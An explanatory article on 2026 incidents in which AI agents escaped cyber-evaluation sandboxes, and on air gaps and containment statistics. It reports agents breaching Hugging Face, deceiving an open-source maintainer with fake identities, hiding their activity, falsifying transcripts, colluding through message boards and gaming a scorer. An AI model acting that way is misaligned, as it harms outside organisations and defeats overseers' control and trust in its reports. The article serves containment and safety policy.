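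Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, which is software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

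On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The activity had begun three days earlier. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable AI models.

AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, although some of the actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledges that the absence of harm sometimes depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier. For example, a member of the public suspected that some of the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment.

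AISI's mistakes contributed. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards breaking rules, but some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive people, because it had thought this unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

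It is also unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real people, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by Simon Willison, who writes about software.

These results give less reason to expect that newer AI models will solve the problem. Of the three models in Anthropic's July report, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all the unsanctioned actions at AISI, even though it is newer than Opus 4.7.

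### Meant to be closed

OpenAI intended to keep its agents off the internet and, in most tests, away from one another. But the agents could install software from an internal service that had internet access. On 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in the service to get online. They also used it to leave messages for other agents.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can use flaws in software to retrieve a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

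Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that could not be solved as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon learned to produce the flags by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how the flags had been obtained. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

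At least some agents recognised that they were going too far. One continued even after writing in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized".

According to OpenAI's technical report, from 11 to 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also used an account at a second company and a customer's application running at a third. The data of OpenAI's own customers was unaffected, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

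Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, which had got online eleven days earlier. On 20 July the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

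OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were online again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

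The repair closed specific routes and removed credentials. But the people in charge of it had not realized that agents were cooperating, so they restarted the same test with the same kind of agents. It is unclear whether stopping the run in June would have prevented the attack, but it would at least have given OpenAI a reason to find out why its agents kept trying to get out.

OpenAI eventually shut down much more. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. It stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July and delayed other large training runs.

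METR's investigation is the best independent evidence on any of these incidents, but OpenAI asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). METR gives the formal start of the period as 26 June, but says it reviewed almost nothing from before 7 July. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

Three investigators spent six days at the company. They had AI agents read much of the material, about 1,300 very long transcripts, and METR describes these agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are probably about right, but they are estimates.

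OpenAI may not have had to report any of this. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Mackenzie Arnold says the attack seemingly would not count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. The article also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that got onto the internet against instructions and published its benchmark results. OpenAI took at least 10 weeks to disclose this. The public record therefore depends heavily on what developers look for and choose to publish.

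### Why can't we compare the rates?

It is tempting to divide the number of incidents by the number of runs and rank the tests by danger. The answer depends on what we count:

| Tests | What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 0.002% |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 runs with a break-in, out of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all seven AI models | 10 runs with an unsanctioned action, out of 122 | 8% |
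| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 runs out of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 run out of 35 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five | 0 runs out of 44 | 0% |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | About 700 attacking agents, out of tens of thousands | Roughly 1% to 4% |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. Counting runs in both rows halves that factor, because the three incidents involved six runs.

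Much of the rest may come from Anthropic counting successful break-ins while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's most serious attempts all failed, so by Anthropic's standard its total might be zero. That would not show that AISI's tests were safer, because at Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006, we would expect only about 0.005 break-ins in AISI's 122 runs.

The runs also differed. Every AISI agent had internet access, while Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained it. Anthropic doesn't say how many had a live connection. If only 1,000 did (an invented number), the rate among them would be 0.6%, about 140 times the figure in the table. The tasks differed too, and some of AISI's seemed impossible to the agents.

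A search can also miss cases, and adding them to the count isn't simple. Anthropic's January incident came from a batch of transcripts outside the original 141,006, so "4 in 141,006" would be wrong. Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about 1 in 120 million, but this rate reflects the size of the search more than the danger of a cyber test.

Even AISI's figure of 8% (10 of 122 runs) is imprecise. If the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. But they were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

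This problem is much worse for OpenAI. Its 700 agents joined one attack after reading each other's messages, so their actions were closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. We can't use a rate per agent to estimate how often such attacks would start, and one attack is too little data to estimate that from.

A low incident rate can still produce incidents regularly. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations lead to an incident, but it runs at least thousands of simulations, usually within two or three days, before an AI model's release. If the true rate were half that limit, 20,000 simulations would produce one incident on average.

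## Should risky AI evaluations be isolated in the same way?

Putting the test computers in the Nevada desert would not have changed the agents' attacks in 2026. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so moving a test environment 1,000 km further away delays an agent's commands by only about five thousandths of a second. Commands also don't weaken with distance as a gas cloud does, and a stolen password works as well from 10,000 km away as from the next room. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security agency, is an ocean away from the laboratories in California, but it now counts the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing among new threats, according to Yeni Şafak's *Australia warns of unprecedented AI threat to infrastructure*.

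The chain from source term to harm still applies, but with different quantities in it:

| Step | Nuclear test | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Source term | Yield of the bomb | What the agents can do, their tools and credentials, and how many are running |
| Pathway | Wind, rain, milk | Network connections, shared software services, staff, files that leave the site |
| Exposure | People and farms under the cloud | Any outside system or person the agents can reach |
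| Time to act | Hours before the cloud arrives | Time until somebody notices and stops the agents |

Evaluators can reduce an agent's permissions, but reducing its capabilities would spoil a test meant to measure them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, with short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke.

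Connections matter most because they determine how much of the rest of the world is exposed. Suppose that one agent attempts an attack on outsiders in 1% of runs, but its test environment has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being connected by mistake. The chance of an attempt that can reach anyone is one in a million per run. A better-behaved agent attempts an attack in only 0.1% of runs, but has live internet access. Its chance is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the agent can't open a connection for itself.)

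The time to detect and stop an agent has no close equivalent in a nuclear test, because nobody can stop a radioactive cloud once it is released. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the July intrusion. If these were spread evenly over three days, the agents took about 240 actions an hour, and stopping them after the first hour would have prevented nearly all of the actions. Detecting an agent usually takes longer than stopping it, as it did at AISI.

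Location does matter in a few cases. An agent that controls a robot or laboratory equipment can hurt people nearby, so an ordinary exclusion zone would help. Borders also affect who may run a test. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new AI models from British testers until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

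### What does an air gap leave open?

An air gap cuts the route that agents took in all the 2026 attacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* defines an air gap as isolating a computer or network "physically or logically", so the term covers two arrangements. Physical isolation leaves no cable or radio link to the outside, while logical isolation may keep the link but block it with software or network settings.

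Logical isolation works only if the settings are correct. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its tests at Irregular were offline. Physical isolation is easier to verify because an inspector can trace the cables and look for wireless equipment without trusting anyone's description of the settings.

Data still crosses a physical gap regularly, because staff have to bring in the AI model and the software it needs, and then take out the results. They usually use removable drives or a tightly controlled transfer system, and each transfer briefly connects the two sides. The number of transfers therefore matters as much to a site's isolation as the absence of a cable.

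A table of evaluation scores can do little harm, but a program that an agent wrote during the evaluation could do a lot if somebody later ran it on a connected computer. Evaluators can limit this risk by taking out only the results they need and examining the rest inside the isolated environment.

People are also a pathway, as they are in a biological laboratory, but an agent has to influence them rather than infect them. It may know more about them than they expect. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. The agent learned all this from information available inside the sandbox.

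The most serious remaining risk is theft of the model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model elsewhere, as many times as they like, without the original safeguards. Stolen weights are more like an escaped pathogen than fallout, because more copies can be made after the theft. A separate test facility could increase this risk, since it would hold another copy that someone could steal.

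An air gap stops outsiders from taking a model's weights over a network, but it doesn't stop an employee who has access to them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 routes of attack, and RAND expects an organisation to need 6 to 12 months to introduce them.

Isolation also protects people only from the copy being tested. If employees are using the same AI model on connected computers, an air gap around the test does not reduce the risk from those copies.

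### The open letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists published an open letter about these tests, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award in computing. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, later counted 499.

The letter asks for three things:

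1. Organisations that develop, test or deploy AI models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately, and should "initially default to air gapping" them.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise ways of giving such AI models more access safely, including internet access.
3. Organisations should have to report containment failures to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

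The word "initially" is important because the signatories accept that some agents will need connections, but want the standards to come first. Infocom explains that, for agents that stay connected, the signatories want permissions to reflect how poorly anyone can predict whether the agents' behaviour will cause a security failure.

The reactor advisers preferred the same order in 1960, and their reasoning applies well to AI evaluations. We need to know much less to rely on a missing network cable than to rely on an agent's training, which requires knowing how the agent will behave in situations nobody has tried. Diana Kelley, a security executive, put the principle as "don't rely on intent, rely on controls" in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*.

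Biological laboratories are a closer comparison than reactors, because they and AI evaluations both depend on barriers and on what staff take out with them. Biologists reserve level 4 for the most dangerous microbes, and AI evaluations could be graded in a similar way. A test of whether an AI system can summarise a contract doesn't need an air gap. The strictest conditions would apply to agents that can find and exploit flaws in software, especially with their filters off. AI systems are harder to sort by hazard than microbes, however. A virus has much the same properties from one year to the next, so a committee can assign it to a level permanently. An AI model's abilities depend on its tools and on how much computing it may use, and the next version may be far more capable.

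LeCun did not sign. CNA reports that he has argued the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. He may be right about the cause of many of them, but this is a weak argument against air gaps, which are a remedy for engineering failures. The signatories blame both the agents' behaviour and poor security practice. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, objected instead that the existing AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

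The request for incident records deserves as much attention as the air gap. The list of 14 foot-and-mouth escapes showed that the 2012 Kansas estimate was implausible, and AI has no comparable public list. The foot-and-mouth list was less useful because nobody had recorded how many laboratories were operating. A register of AI incidents would have the same weakness unless organisations also reported how many tests they ran and with what access.

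### Would isolated tests still be useful?

Isolation can make a test less realistic, which is why AISI had allowed internet access. An isolated agent that fails at a task may lack the skill, or it may only lack a tool it could have downloaded. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves an AI system can do at least that much, so evaluations establish lower bounds on capability. Without internet access, the lower bound is still valid but may be too low. A developer could then release an AI model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

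Evaluators can recover much of the realism lost through isolation by using a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks and defence. AISI has tested seven AI models on two custom-built ranges, which require long sequences of steps in complex environments. Evaluators can also copy the tools an attacker would download into the isolated environment before the test starts.

Simulations can reveal dangerous behavior as well as skill. In September 2026, AISI found in simulations that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people then install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Unlike in July, no real maintainer was involved.

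An open internet connection can also make a result less reliable. According to Infocom, Kimi K3, an AI model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the limits of its sandbox and copied the answers to an evaluation from GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A high score obtained that way is weak evidence that the model can carry out an attack.

But a range contains only what its designers thought to include. If AISI had closed off its simulated networks in July, they might have contained no maintainers to deceive, and the tests would then not have revealed this behaviour. Designers can make a range realistic in this respect only after somebody has noticed the behaviour, which is a good reason to share incident reports.

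Some work needs the internet, such as testing whether an agent can use live websites that nobody can copy in full. A compromise is to let agents reach only an approved list of addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. Three US agencies recommend this in guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An approved list is weaker than an air gap, since OpenAI's agents got out in July through a connection the company had permitted.

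Cost is harder to assess because few organisations publish what their test environments cost. Leading AI models need a lot of specialised hardware, and a disconnected site couldn't rent extra capacity over the internet. Public evaluators also have very unequal budgets. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has £360 million in government backing, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. Under a strict rule, developers could be the only ones able to afford the riskiest tests of their own products. A shared facility would reduce that problem.

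Leaving tests connected also has drawbacks. After AISI stopped the runs in July, it could not resume most of its work for about nine weeks. The people exposed could face much greater disruption. The Australian Signals Directorate has told operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to run essential services for three months while disconnected from everything else. Heidi Hutchison, an official there, called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience" in iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*. Her advice concerns attacks in general, but it shows how burdensome isolation is for the operators who have to prepare for them. Disconnecting a few test sites in advance is much easier than disconnecting thousands of water and power companies in an emergency.

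### A hazard that can search for a way out

Fallout goes where the wind takes it. An agent can try one exit after another, and this changes the calculation.

Suppose that a test environment has 100 possible ways out, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a usable flaw. A hazard that met just one of them at random would get through 1% of the time. An agent that can try all 100 and recognise a flaw when it finds one gets through whenever there is at least one:

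1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, or 63% of the time.

Making each exit ten times safer lowers the figure to about 10%, while removing 99 of the exits lowers it to 1%. An air gap helps mainly by removing exits, so fewer barriers have to be perfect.

The US agencies apparently expect agents to behave like this. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise operators to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the American government's current term for very advanced AI.)

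Defenders can use the same ability. In July 2026, AISI described using leading AI models to look for faulty settings on its own research platform. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest AI models try to escape from its test environments, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, but a more capable model may escape even if those attempts fail. The agencies add that operators should use AI systems for such tests only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, so the escape attempts also need a safe site.

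The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* takes this argument further. It predicts that computer security will take years to become strong enough to contain AI reliably, while AI capabilities will advance much faster. It concludes that there may be many more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down. Isolation provides some time, but developers still have to decide how capable an AI model they should create before security catches up.

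### What has changed since July?

AISI had promised three changes before it resumed its riskiest evaluations. It reported making them, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October. It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. It could then resume most of its evaluations, though it described this as the first phase of the work.

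These changes address the causes AISI had identified in July. Live monitoring is probably the most valuable, because the agents had been active for three days before anyone noticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by 12 October AISI was testing newer AI models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the new controls apply to agents that were not part of the July tests.

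OpenAI went further in restricting connections. It wrote in November that the responsible approach is to train its most advanced AI models without live internet access. It now puts agents in sandboxes with limited privileges, runs those sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that keep the work separate from the physical machine), and cuts off the whole computer cluster from the internet. It also monitors every internal use in which an AI model has tools.

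OpenAI presents these as layers, so that another may hold if one fails. How much protection the extra layers add depends on whether they can fail together, as with the two filters installed by the same crew. A mistake in the software that manages the whole cluster could affect several layers. OpenAI's description of "network and cloud perimeters" suggests logical isolation more than physical, though OpenAI may use both.

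Governments have mostly issued advice. On 16 October, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Near-misses are more common than disasters, so an organisation that counts them can learn sooner.

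The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent into doing harm. That makes sense for studying agents' own behaviour, but the owner of a damaged computer would want both kinds of case reported.

The agencies also advise organisations to start or resume a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The panel that reviewed underground nuclear tests was more independent, since its members had to ignore cost and schedule, which a company's leaders can hardly do. The agencies recommend external auditors as well, but an auditor who checks the controls doesn't necessarily have the power to stop a test.

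Britain plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards. AISI says it does not want to impose requirements itself.

Nobody appears to have announced a dedicated, permanently disconnected facility for dangerous AI evaluations, comparable to Plum Island or the Nevada range. OpenAI's closed-off cluster comes closest, but it belongs to the developer. An independent facility would let outside evaluators test AI models under conditions that the developer didn't control. Its operators would have to persuade developers to hand over their models' weights, though, which may be harder than building the facility.

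### How many clean runs are enough?

After an evaluator has improved a test environment, it is natural to run it many times and count the escapes. Suppose that each run has the same probability p of an escape and that the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is reasonably compatible with n clean runs, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

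(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is very close to

p = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true risk per run were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no escapes.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of an escape per run |
|---|---|
| 122 | about 1 in 41 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
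| 423,000 | 1 in 141,000 |

The first row uses the 122 runs in AISI's July tests. Even if all of them had been clean, the result would still have been compatible with a problem in one run in 41.

Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among about 141,000. To show that the risk was now at most 1 in 141,000, or an average of one break-in per review of that size, an evaluator would need 3 × 141,000 = 423,000 clean runs, about 3,500 times as many as AISI ran in July. A single escape would raise the requirement to about 669,000 runs.

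Even that result would not be very reassuring for a large developer. If the true risk were 1 in 141,000, another 141,000 runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one break-in.

The assumption of independence fails because many runs share an environment, as they did at Irregular. Suppose that 423,000 runs come in batches of 1,000, and that each batch shares one set of settings, which is either right or wrong. The evaluator has then checked only 423 sets of settings, and the upper bound on the share of faulty ones is 3 ÷ 423, or 1 in 141. Repeating a run in a correctly configured environment provides almost no evidence about whether the next environment will be configured correctly.

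The risk doesn't stay constant either. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that test results support statistical predictions about tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how far they apply in other contexts. A new AI model changes the risk even if the tasks stay the same. AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks leading AI models can complete on their own doubles every few months. An evaluator who took a year to collect 423,000 clean runs would have learned mostly about outdated agents.

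An escape may also go undetected, as those in the six runs in Anthropic's review did until July. If the evaluator's checks detect only half of all escapes, the upper bound doubles to 6 ÷ n, and the evaluator needs 846,000 apparently clean runs.

Evaluators can estimate the risk of escape in far fewer runs than waiting for accidents would take if they split the problem, as an event tree does, into how often agents try to leave and how often those attempts succeed. They can measure how often agents try with, for instance, canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches something outside its limits. They can measure how often attempts succeed by staging deliberate escapes. If agents try to leave in no more than 1 run in 100, and 3,000 staged attempts all fail, the combined risk is at most roughly 1 in 100,000 per run. This estimate assumes that the staged attempts are as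 varied and as skilful as the real ones.

The security executive Ram Varadarajan told SecurityInfoWatch that testing can uncover vulnerabilities but can't prove that none exist. Clean runs are therefore most useful for catching a bad environment early, but they can't replace knowing what the environment is connected to.

### What should a site assessment state?

The Australian guidance asks organisations to work out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions and network access before testing begins. A written site assessment could build on this. It would say little about the surrounding population, but it would have to state at least the following:

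1. The source term: which version of the AI model will run, which safeguards are off, how many agents there will be and for how long, and what tools and credentials they will have.
2. Every connection to other systems, including software services, remote access for staff, and links run by contractors. The assessment should name who checked each one, and when. A statement in the agents' instructions that there is no internet access doesn't count as a check.
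3. What the agents could reach if the main barrier failed completely. The reactor committee asked this about its containment buildings, and here the answer may be the whole internet. It should include any real organisation whose name or web address matches a fictional target.
4. How long it takes to notice an escape and to stop every agent, as measured in drills. The plan should also cover what happens if the monitoring itself fails.
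5. What will leave the site, including results, programs, drives and copies of the weights, and who has to approve each transfer.
6. Why the test needs the access it has. If a cyber range would answer the question nearly as well, the evaluator should use the range.
7. The evidence for any probability it gives, including how many separately configured environments were tested and what share of escapes the monitoring would miss.
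8. Who can refuse permission, whether they would gain from the test going ahead, and whom the evaluator will warn if something gets out.

The evaluator should also keep a record of what ran. SC Media's commentary suggests a receipt for each evaluation, modelled on companies' records of software changes, that lists the version, the settings, who approved them and what changed. If someone found a faulty setting three months later, the receipts would show which tests it affected.

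The site assessment for an AI evaluation should expire whenever the model, its tools or its connections change, even if every earlier run finished without incident. By contrast, a reactor's assessment can remain useful for years because the reactor stays much the same.
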